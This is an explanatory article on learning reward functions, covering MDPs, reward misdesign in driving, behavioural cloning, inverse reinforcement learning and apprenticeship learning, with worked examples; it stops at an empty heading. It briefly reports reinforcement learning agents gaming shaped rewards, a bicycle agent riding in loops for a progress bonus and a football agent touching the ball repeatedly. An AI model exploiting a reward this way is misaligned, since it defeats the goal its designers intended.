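# Learning reward functions from demonstrations and human preferences: from inverse reinforcement learning to Atari

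## What a reward function is and why one would learn it

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a program infers the goal it should pursue from what people do or what they judge to be good. It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the program that makes the decisions) acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward at each step, and changes its behaviour to increase the total over time. The reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers, and textbooks mostly take it as given. That is reasonable for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but not for driving a car well. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed reversing the problem by observing someone's behaviour and finding the reward function it serves.

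### A decision problem small enough to solve by hand

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

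Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example with five states arranged in a column. The top and bottom states end the episode. Between them, from top to bottom, are s1, s2 and s3, where the agent can move up or down. Moving into the bottom state brings a reward of 1, and every other move brings 0. Moves always succeed, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. Discounting makes later rewards count for less. The next move's reward counts in full, and a reward k moves later is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight down from s1 receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

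A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted total reward from s onwards. Its Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the same total for an agent that first takes action a and only then follows π. The two determine each other through the Bellman equations, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto derive in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*:

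Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) V^π(s′)

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s, a)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The value of a state is the average value of its actions, weighted by how often the policy picks each. Suppose an agent chooses its action by coin flip in every cell, with γ = 0.9. From s1, it leaves by the top half the time with no reward and otherwise moves to s2, so V(s1) = 0.45 V(s2). For the other two cells, V(s2) = 0.45 V(s1) + 0.45 V(s3) and V(s3) = 0.5 + 0.45 V(s2). Solving the three equations gives values of about 0.17 for s1, 0.38 for s2 and 0.67 for s3.

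An optimal policy does at least as well as any other policy from every state. Its values obey the same equations with a maximum in place of the average:

V∗(s) = max_a Q∗(s, a)

Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) max_a′ Q∗(s′, a′)

One way to solve these is to start with every value at zero and apply the right-hand side again and again. In the column, the first sweep gives s3 the value 1, the second gives s2 the value 0.9, and the third gives s1 the value 0.81, after which nothing changes. The Q-values follow for any choice of γ:

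| Cell and action | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s1, down | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| s2, up | 0 | 0.729 | 1 |
| s2, down | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| s3, up | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| s3, down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that knows the optimal Q-values needs no further planning, because it only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value in its current state. Large problems have too many states to fill in a table of every Q-value. Backgammon, for example, has about 10^20 states, so the agent must estimate Q-values from experience.

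In the last column, where there is no discounting, going up from s2 is as good as going down, since the agent can always come back. Sutton and Barto set a version of this problem as an exercise, in which a robot gets +1 for escaping a maze and nothing otherwise, and never gets any faster at escaping. The usual fix is a reward of −1 for every step before the exit. But if we subtract 1 from every reward in our example, still with γ = 1, the optimal agent starting from s1 takes the wrong exit, because walking down earns −1, −1 and 0, a total of −2, while leaving at the top earns −1. (In a task that never ends, with γ below 1, the same subtraction would shift all values equally and leave the optimal behaviour unchanged.) In both cases the optimisation worked correctly, but the designer misjudged which behaviour the rewards would favour.

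### Why a good driver cannot write down good driving

Reward functions for real tasks are harder to specify because several things matter at once. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Let φ(s) be a list of numbers, called features, that measure such things in state s. A natural reward function is then the weighted sum R(s) = w · φ(s). The designer has to supply the weights w, which means deciding, for example, how many metres of following distance one lane change is worth. Abbeel and Ng write that although they can drive competently, they do not believe they could specify these weights with confidence. They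 add that the goal may be easy to state in English, for instance as the driver's personal happiness. It is harder to express that goal as a function of states that a program can compute.

In practice, engineers reportedly adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue. In 13 of them the reward included shaping, which means extra reward for behaviour that the designer expects to help, on top of reward for the outcomes that matter. Some designers rewarded the agent for staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight, and one penalised lane changes, which also discourages moving away from a swerving car. A restricted form called potential shaping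 leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but ad hoc shaping like this has no such guarantee. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Knox and colleagues also tested whether each reward function ranked drives as people would and whether it tolerated a sensible amount of risk. Most of the functions failed, and on some tests all of them did. Specialists had designed and published these functions, so inexperience is a poor explanation. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found no comprehensive method for validating a driving reward, only eight manual checks that are impractical in a domain this complex. Driving may be an extreme case because it has many stakeholders and a long delay between an action and its result. But in 2023 Booth and colleagues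 showed that reinforcement learning practitioners struggle to design rewards even for a toy world called Hungry-Thirsty, which is why *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used it as a testbed.

### What else a person can supply

Someone who cannot write a reward function for driving can still give a demonstration by driving while a computer records the states and actions. They can also watch the machine drive and judge the result, either by grading it or by saying which of two drives was better. Writing a reward function requires an explicit formula, worked out in advance for situations nobody has seen yet. Demonstrating requires skill at the task, so a person cannot demonstrate how to move a six-legged robot or play a game they are bad at. Judging requires only the ability to recognise good behaviour on sight. Knox and colleagues rely on that ability when they test a reward function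 against human consensus about which of two trajectories is better. People agree on the answer, though none of them could supply the reward function's weights.

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that designers can specify a reward without knowing how to solve the problem, as long as they know how to rate solutions. The agent can therefore become more skilled than its designer, which is how a program could beat the best human Go player in 2016. Roy is discussing rewards written as rules, and Go has an obvious one. If people judge the agent's behaviour instead, they still don't need to know how to solve the problem, and nobody has to write a rule for rating solutions.

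### Copying the actions

The simplest way to use demonstrations is imitation learning, which, as the term is used here, trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions without learning a reward. Its simplest form is called behavioural cloning. Roy derives it from the probability of a recorded trajectory, which is the product of the probability of the starting state, the transition probabilities, and the policy's probability of each action. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so making the recordings as likely as possible means maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over all recorded state-action pairs. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same method used to train an image classifier, and it requires neither a simulator nor knowledge of the transition probabilities.

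Copying an expert's actions has a well-known weakness. The training data contain the states that the expert visits, and a small mistake takes the copy to a slightly different state. A human driver, for example, hardly ever drifts towards the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. With little data to guide it, a copy that drifts there steers badly and drifts further. Suppose the copy errs with probability 1% at each step and never recovers from an error. On average, it gets about 37 steps wrong over 100 steps and about 114 over 200. If each error affected only its own step, the averages would be 1 and 2. This is why the classic guarantee for imitation learning is a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also explains the bound by the way errors add up along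 the trajectory.

How bad the problem is depends on the setting. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) summarises the theory. With discrete states and actions, errors seem to compound fairly mildly, and Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that a different training loss can remove the penalty for long tasks. In continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2025 that changing the learning procedure alone cannot stop errors from growing exponentially. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a bound in which a small training error can grow as 2^H over H steps for a policy that uses only the current state.

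A common remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the learner acts, the expert names the correct action in each state the learner reached, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. In simulated walking tasks, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the loss from plain copying rose strongly with task length, while the loss from DAgger rose more weakly. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, with a learner able to represent the expert's policy, had shown little such growth. The paper concludes that the main cause may be the learner's inability to represent the expert's policy, more than a shortage of recordings. Either way, DAgger takes a lot of expert time, because an expert must be available to label states that a competent person would not have reached.

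The other weakness, which more recordings do not fix, is that the objective trains the policy to match the demonstrator, bad habits included. The policy may do slightly better than the demonstrator by always taking the demonstrator's most frequent action in each situation, which leaves out random slips, but the objective does not favor better strategies. This hardly matters for driving to work, but it matters a great deal for tasks where one hopes to beat human performance (Roy mentions energy grids and the design of molecules).

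### The case for learning the reward

Abbeel and Ng argue for learning the reward function instead. They write that all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* credits to Ng and Russell. If so, the reward function is what one should extract from a demonstration.

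In one of their own test worlds, a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the reward is much more succinct than the policy. A policy must specify an action for each of the 16,384 cells, while the reward needs only 64 weights, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells, and about nine in ten of those are zero. With so much less to learn, a program that inferred the weights performed nearly as well as the expert after a few demonstrations. A program that copied the expert, and acted at random wherever it had not seen the expert act, needed far more. The test favored inferring the weights, because the true reward had exactly the form that the program assumed.

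A reward function can transfer to a changed environment where a copied policy fails. If the two buttons in the column of five cells are swapped, so that "down" moves the agent up, the copied policy still presses "down" and walks out at the top. The reward function, 1 for reaching the bottom cell, is still correct, and solving the Bellman equations again gives the new policy. Learning a reward also leaves room to improve on the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, not necessarily succeeding, so an agent that optimises the same reward may do better.

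However, a learned reward is useful only once an agent has solved the corresponding MDP, which takes a simulator or a good deal of trial and error, whereas a copied policy is ready to run. "Robust" is also the most doubtful of the three adjectives when the reward is an estimate, since optimisation will push the agent towards any state that the estimate rates too highly. The approach also depends on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. Murphy notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal, and that a reward based only on the present state is often not enough. In the video game Minecraft, for example, a single moment may not show whether the player has sheared a sheep for its wool.

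Researchers who learn a reward also need to check whether it is right. Driving has no true reward to compare it with, so Abbeel and Ng could not score their simulated drivers. The Atari test suite, a collection of old console games run in an emulator, avoids this problem. The screen images are the states, the joystick moves are the actions and the game's points are the reward. Researchers can hide the points from the agent, let it learn a reward from people, and then use the hidden points to measure how well the learned reward worked.

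## 1998–2000: the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, described the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as finding the reward function that an agent is maximising, given a record of its behaviour and a model of its environment. An observer may want the reward function in order to understand the agent's behaviour. For example, a biologist who studies foraging bees can measure the nectar in each flower, but cannot see how a bee weighs nectar against flying distance or predators. The observer may also want a machine to take over the agent's task. According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Russell also argued that a reward function transfers to a changed environment better than a copied policy does.

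Control engineers had asked much the same question 34 years earlier. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started from a control law (an engineer's term for a policy) and looked for every scoring rule that would make it optimal. He gave a complete answer for cases where the system and control law were linear and unchanging, the controller could measure every state variable, the scoring rule was quadratic (using the square of the distance from a target, for example), and there was only one control input. By 1994 control theorists could handle any number of inputs by solving linear matrix inequalities, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Engineers on a NASA-funded project in the 1960s also applied the idea to people. They assumed that a human operator at a manual control was optimising something, and tried to compute what it was.

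Quadratic costs suit an autopilot that has to hold a course, but not a maze or a board game, where the reward can be in any state. Russell's version of the question allowed any Markov decision process.

### When is a known policy optimal?

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with the easiest case. There are finitely many states, the reward R(s) depends only on the state, and the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the entire policy of the observed agent, usually called the expert. For brevity, they wrote a1 for the expert's action in every state, though that action may be "left" in one state and "right" in another.

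With N states, the rewards form a column R of N numbers, and the values of the states under the expert's policy form a column V. For each action a, P_a is an N × N table in which row s gives the probability of reaching each state after action a in state s. The Bellman equation from the previous section then becomes

V = R + γ P_a1 V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a1)^−1 R

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse matrix has a simple meaning. Its row s lists how often the expert will visit each state when starting from s, with later visits discounted. Multiplying those visits by the rewards gives the value of s.

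A policy is optimal exactly when the agent can never gain by choosing a different action once and then returning to the policy. In every state, the Q-value of a1 must be at least the Q-value of any other action a. Both Q-values contain the same R(s), which cancels, and dividing by γ leaves P_a1 V ≥ P_a V. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^−1 R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a1

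The left-hand side is a column with one number per state, and every number must be at least zero. Each number is the average value of the next state after the expert's action, minus the average value of the next state after action a. If all the numbers are above zero, no other policy is optimal.

Everything to the left of R is known, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. A grid of 25 cells with four actions gives 75 inequalities. This made the problem tractable, because computers can quickly search the solutions of even thousands of linear inequalities.

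### What an expert's behaviour leaves open

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always work. The expert switches in A and stays in B. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an expert who starts in B collects R(B) at every step, so V(B) = 10 R(B). An expert who starts in A collects R(A) once and then moves to B, so V(A) = R(A) + 9 R(B).

In both states the expert's action leads to B and the other action leads to A. Both inequalities therefore require V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to

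R(B) ≥ R(A)

The same result holds for any other discount factor. The expert's behaviour shows that B is at least as good as A, but not how much better it is or whether either state has a positive reward. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B fit the behaviour, as do −100 and −99, or 5 and 5. Watching the expert for longer would not help, because the observer already knows what the expert does in every state.

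A reward of zero in both states also fits the expert's behavior. When every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so this reward function fits any expert's behavior in any environment. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy.

### Choosing one reward with a linear program

All three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* deal with degeneracy by preferring rewards that make the expert's choices look clearly better than the alternatives. For a known policy, the algorithm solves this problem:

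maximise Σ_s min_{a≠a1} [(P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)^−1 R] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition above and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for every s

Here P_a(s) is row s of the table P_a. The first sum adds up the gaps between the expert's action and the second-best action in each state. The all-zero reward has no gaps, so it scores zero. The bound R_max is necessary because doubling every reward doubles every gap, so without a limit the best score would be infinite. The second sum penalises the total size of the rewards, with a weight λ that the user chooses. It favours reward functions that are zero in most states, on the theory that a simple explanation is more likely to be right. A Bayesian version of IRL in 2007 reinterpreted this penalty as a prior belief about rewards. After a standard rewriting of the minimum and the absolute values, the whole problem is a linear program, which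 maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities.

A row of three cells shows what the penalty does. The agent can move left or right, and a move into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. The expert always moves right and so ends up in cell 3 for good. With γ = 0.9, the three gaps add up to

3.8 R(3) − 1.8 R(2) − 2 R(1)

A non-zero reward in a cell improves the score only if the size of its coefficient here exceeds λ. With R_max = 1, the linear program returns the following rewards:

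| λ | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| between 1.8 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Increasing λ makes the reward simpler until, at some point, it becomes zero in every state. A natural choice is a λ just below that point, which here gives the simple explanation that the expert wants to be in cell 3.

That explanation may still be wrong. Suppose the expert dislikes cell 1 and is indifferent between the other two, so that the true rewards are −1, 0 and 0. Always moving right is optimal under those rewards as well, but the linear program doesn't return them for any λ. The difference would matter if someone added a door from cell 2 to a side room with a reward of 0. The expert would be just as happy to stay in the side room as to go to cell 3, while a machine with the inferred reward would go to cell 3.

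Ng and Russell tested the linear program on a 5 × 5 grid in which only one cell carried a reward. The Gradient uses their figures to show that increasing the penalty λ made the recovered reward simpler and, at a suitable value, brought it close to the true one. The test was favourable to the method because the penalty pushes the reward towards zero in almost every cell, and the true reward was zero in 24 of the 25.

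### Too many states for a table

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so the rewards can't be listed in a finite column R. Ng and Russell's second algorithm instead writes the reward as a weighted sum of features φ_1 to φ_d, as in the highway example, and solves for the weights α_1 to α_d.

Values are sums of rewards, so the value of the expert's policy is V = α_1 V_1 + … + α_d V_d, where V_i is the value the policy would have if φ_i were the only reward. The optimality condition is again linear, now in the d weights α_i instead of the N rewards.

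Each state has its own set of inequalities and there are infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks only a sample of states. The chosen features may also be too crude to express any nontrivial reward that makes the expert optimal, so the algorithm lets inequalities fail but penalizes the failures. Positive gaps count toward a solution's score at their actual size, and negative gaps count against it at twice their size.

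Ng and Russell tested their method on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The true reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top. They built their reward from 26 bell-shaped curves spaced evenly along the car's position, and the fitted reward largely reproduced the true pattern. By design, these curves depended only on position, so the program could not have produced a reward for driving fast.

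### Learning from recorded behaviour

In practice, an observer has recordings of a human driver but cannot write down the driver's policy for every state. Ng and Russell's third algorithm needs only sampled trajectories from the expert and a simulator for trying out other policies.

For each recording, the algorithm adds up each feature over time with the usual discounting, and then averages the totals over all recordings. These averages estimate the expert's feature expectations. The value of any policy from the starting state is the weighted sum of its feature expectations, so the algorithm can compare policies without knowing what they do in each state. It then runs a loop:

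1. Start with one arbitrary policy and estimate its feature expectations in the simulator.
2. Find weights, each between −1 and 1, that make the expert's value exceed the value of every policy found so far by as much as possible in total. Shortfalls again count double.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the resulting reward.
4. Add that policy to the list and return to step 2, until the user is satisfied with the result or runs out of patience.

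We can work through the loop by hand on the row of three cells. Let each cell have a feature that is 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise, and start every run in cell 1. The expert spends one step in cell 1, one in cell 2 and the rest in cell 3, so with γ = 0.9 its feature expectations are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. Suppose the arbitrary first policy always moves left. It never leaves cell 1, so its feature expectations are 10, 0 and 0.

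The expert's advantage over this policy is −9α_1 + 0.9α_2 + 8.1α_3, which is largest for weights of −1, 1 and 1. These weights give cells 2 and 3 the same reward, so the reinforcement learning step might return a policy that alternates between them, with feature expectations of about 1, 4.74 and 4.26.

In the second round, the weights have to favor the expert over both policies. The expert's combined advantage is about −9α_1 − 2.94α_2 + 11.94α_3, so the weight on cell 2 changes sign and the weights become −1, −1 and 1. The best policy for that reward is to move right and stay in cell 3, as the expert does. The first round had given cell 2 too much weight, and comparing the expert with the policy that exploited this error corrected it.

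Step 3 takes the most computation because every round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Arora and Doshi note that this step accounts for most of the running time of IRL methods generally. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state, so the method quickly becomes slow as variables are added.

### Rewards that differ without changing behaviour

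Some of the ambiguity in IRL is harmless, because some changes to a reward function can never affect the optimal policy. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which ones in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They were studying shaping, which adds extra rewards to help an agent learn and had caused some odd failures. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that received a bonus for progress towards the goal while learning to ride a bicycle. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus over and over.

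The safe form of shaping starts with any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. A move from s to s′ then earns an additional

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, all but one of these terms cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s′) for the state it reaches, and the second move, discounted by γ, subtracts the same amount. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s) for the starting state s remains. This lowers the Q-value of every action in s by Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. A bonus for approaching the goal is therefore safe if the agent loses it again when it rides away.

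The two-state world provides a numerical check. Let R(A) = 0, R(B) = 1 and γ = 0.9, and choose the potentials Φ(A) = 10 and Φ(B) = 0. Staying in A now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the other moves follow in the same way:

| State and action | Reward before | Reward after | Optimal Q-value before | Optimal Q-value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | −1 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| A, switch | 0 | −10 | 9 | −1 |
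| B, stay | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B, switch | 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The reward for leaving B is now ten times the reward for staying. But an agent that leaves loses 10 when it comes back, and staying in B is still optimal. Both Q-values for A have dropped by 10, while those for B are unchanged.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change of this kind that is safe for all transition probabilities. Any other addition to the rewards makes the agent behave worse by the original standard in some environment.

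For IRL, this means that every reward that fits an expert belongs to an infinite family of rewards that fit equally well. Ng and Russell exclude most of this family by letting rewards depend only on the current state. In the two-state world, for example, F depends on the current state alone only if A and B have the same potential, in which case it shifts all rewards by the same amount. Confusing a reward with its shaped version does no harm anyway, because both make the same behaviour optimal in any environment. But confusing the reward of the expert who avoids cell 1 with that of the expert who seeks cell 3 does matter, because the two rewards lead to different behaviour once the door opens. Later theorems describe in detail which differences between rewards can be inferred from behaviour.

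### What the method demanded

The condition for optimality contains the transition probabilities, so the observer has to know them. Suppose the expert stays in A because its "switch" button is broken. An observer who believes the button works will conclude that A is at least as good as B, even though the expert may prefer B. Arora and Doshi likewise note that if the expert's movements are noisy, the model has to include that noise accurately or the inferred reward will be less accurate.

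The expert also has to be optimal, and the exact version of the method allows no mistakes. An expert might prefer state B but, out of habit, stay in whichever state it is in. Its choice in A implies V(A) ≥ V(B), and its choice in B implies V(B) ≥ V(A). Only equal rewards satisfy both, so the method cannot recover the preference for B. The penalised versions avoid this failure, but they still look for rewards under which every other policy does worse than the expert's. Ng and Russell listed suboptimal experts among the problems for future work, and human demonstrators are usually suboptimal.

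Even with a perfect expert and a perfect model, someone has to choose among the rewards that fit. The largest gap and the smallest total reward are reasonable criteria, but Ng and Russell offered them as heuristics and acknowledged that others might serve as well. Judging the choice is also hard. Arora and Doshi explain that comparing the inferred reward values with the true ones is misleading, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Counting the states in which the resulting policies disagree is also misleading when a single wrong action can ruin the task. They favour measuring how much value the learned policy loses under the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, which the experimenter does in a 5 × 5 grid, having written it, but not when studying drivers or bees.

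## 2004–2006: matching what the expert achieves instead of recovering the reward

Ng and Russell had only heuristics for choosing among the rewards that fit an expert's behavior. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng showed that a machine can perform as well as the expert without knowing the true reward, as long as its policy has the same feature expectations as the expert's.

### Why equal features mean equal reward

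Suppose the true reward is R(s) = w∗ · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k known features with values between 0 and 1, and nobody knows the weights w∗. Write μ(π) for the feature expectations of a policy π, so that its value is w∗ · μ(π), as in Ng and Russell's third algorithm. If μ_E stands for the expert's feature expectations, and a policy π comes within a distance ε of them, then

|value of π − value of the expert| = |w∗ · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w∗‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

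The first inequality holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The second uses the convention that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1 and the length of w∗ at most 1.

The bound holds for all such weights at once. A learner that crashes as rarely as the demonstrator and spends as much time in each lane earns the same reward, however the demonstrator weighs crashes against lane choice. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in that approximation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches this reformulation.

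### The max-margin loop

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng kept the loop from 2000, which alternates between choosing weights and finding the best policy for them, but changed how it chooses the weights and when it stops. In each round, the loop chooses the weights w, with length at most 1, for which the expert outscores the best of the policies found so far by the widest margin t. It stops when t is at most ε.

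The earlier loop added up the expert's advantages over all previous policies. This one uses only the smallest advantage, which makes choosing the weights the same problem as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. A machine can mix the previous policies by choosing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of those of its parts, and the margin t is the distance from μ_E to the feature expectations of the nearest mixture.

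For example, a robot at a fork in a corridor can wait, enter the left room or enter the right room, and neither room has a way out. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The first feature is 1 only in the left room, and the second is 1 only in the right room. Waiting forever has feature expectations (0, 0), going left has (9, 0) and going right has (0, 9). The expert goes left on two runs out of three and right on the third, so the expert's feature expectations are μ_E = (6, 3).

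The loop starts with the policy that waits, at (0, 0). In the first round, the best weights point from there towards the expert. They are about (0.89, 0.45), with a margin of 6.71, and the best policy under them is to go left, which gives (9, 0). In the second round, the expert has to beat both policies. The best weights are now (0, 1), with a margin of 3, and the best policy under them is to go right. In the third round, no weights put the expert ahead of all three policies, so the margin is 0 and the loop stops. Going left with probability 2/3 and right with probability 1/3 matches the expert exactly.

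### The projection method

Finding the widest margin takes a solver for quadratic programs. A simpler variant keeps only one point, μ̄, which is the feature expectations of the current mixture, and uses w = μ_E − μ̄ as the weights. When reinforcement learning returns a policy with feature expectations μ_i, the method moves μ̄ along the line towards μ_i and stops at the point closest to the expert:

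μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ_i − μ̄), where α = (μ_i − μ̄) · (μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_i − μ̄‖²

In the corridor, the first weights are (6, 3) and the best policy is again to go left. Here α = 54/81 = 2/3, so μ̄ moves to (6, 0), a distance of 3 from the expert. The second weights are (0, 3) and the best policy is to go right. Now α = 27/117 ≈ 0.23, so μ̄ moves to (4.62, 2.08), a distance of 1.66 from the expert. The mixture still waits at the fork on about a quarter of its runs because it includes the arbitrary starting policy, whose share shrinks only gradually in later rounds.

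In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) recognised the projection method as a case of the Frank-Wolfe optimisation algorithm from 1956. A known addition to that algorithm, the away step, directly reduces the weight left on a bad policy. In the corridor, an ordinary third round would reduce the distance from 1.66 to 1.43, while an away step would reduce it to 0.27. They proved that with away steps the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and the modified method also converged faster in their grid world and driving simulator.

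### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both of their versions stop after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

In practice the learner also has to estimate μ_E from recordings. To perform within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to have m independent recorded trajectories, where

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

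With 15 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible return, the first factor is 30/0.01 = 3,000 and the second is ln 600, about 6.4. The bound therefore comes to about 19,000 trajectories, or about 640 hours of driving at two minutes each. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment also had 15 features, but they used a single two-minute demonstration and ran the loop for 30 rounds. For the numbers above, the explicit bound in their proof gives about 11,000 rounds.

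The theorem gives an amount of data that is always enough, so it has to cover the worst case for every feature at once. It also counts a long drive as one trajectory, although the drive contains many stretches of traffic to learn from. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) removed the factor k from the number of demonstrations, but its constants are larger, and the same example still needs about 11,500. So the theorems explain why the method works, but they don't help in deciding how many recordings to collect.

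Syed and Schapire also pointed out that a learner that matches the expert's features earns about the same reward as the expert, even when the expert does badly. If only the left room has any reward, the expert in the corridor earns 6 out of a possible 9, and so does its imitator. Their own algorithm can do better than the expert when the designer knows which features are good. Suppose another expert enters each room on a third of its runs and waits forever on the remaining third, so its feature expectations are (3, 3). A policy that always enters a room, choosing by coin flip, has (4.5, 4.5) and is better for any positive weights. Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds that policy, while the projection method reproduces the waiting.

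### A grid and five ways to drive

Abbeel and Ng first tested the loop on the 128 × 128 grid of 64 regions described earlier. Moves failed 30% of the time, sending the agent in a random direction, and γ was 0.99. The two versions converged at similar speeds, with projection slightly ahead. For the same tolerance of a tenth of the largest return, the theorem would require about 100,000 demonstrations, but a few were enough in practice. The program needed even fewer when it was told in advance which regions had any reward. Two of the rival methods copied the expert's usual action in each region. They did better than cell-by-cell copying when there were few demonstrations, but they never reached the expert's level, because one rule per region is too coarse to express a good policy.

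The second test was a simulated highway on which the learner's car always travels at 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic. It can use any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five features record the car's lateral position, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the authors demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" style avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right. The "nasty" style hits as many cars as possible. Two other styles keep to the right, but one leaves the road to avoid cars and the other returns to the road to hit them. The fifth style stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars.

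The published feature expectations for lateral position add up to 1, so they can be read as shares of driving time:

| Style | Driver | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Human | 0.0% | 13.3% | 20.3% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| | Learned | 0.0% | 9.0% | 22.9% | 60.4% | 7.6% |
| Nasty | Human | 11.7% | 6.3% | 46.7% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| | Learned | 13.3% | 10.5% | 32.0% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
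| Right lane, nasty | Human | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 29.1% | 70.6% |
| | Learned | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Middle lane | Human | 6.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Learned | 5.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The match is close for most entries, though the learned nasty driver spends noticeably less time in the middle lane than its teacher. The loop returns a list of policies, and the theory guarantees only that at least one of them is nearly as good as the expert under the true reward. Which one depends on the unknown weights, so Abbeel and Ng looked at the candidates and picked one for each style. They could instead have mixed the policies, as in the corridor. Mixing needs no human judgment, but it can produce a car that drives differently from one trip to the next.

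### What the learned weights are worth

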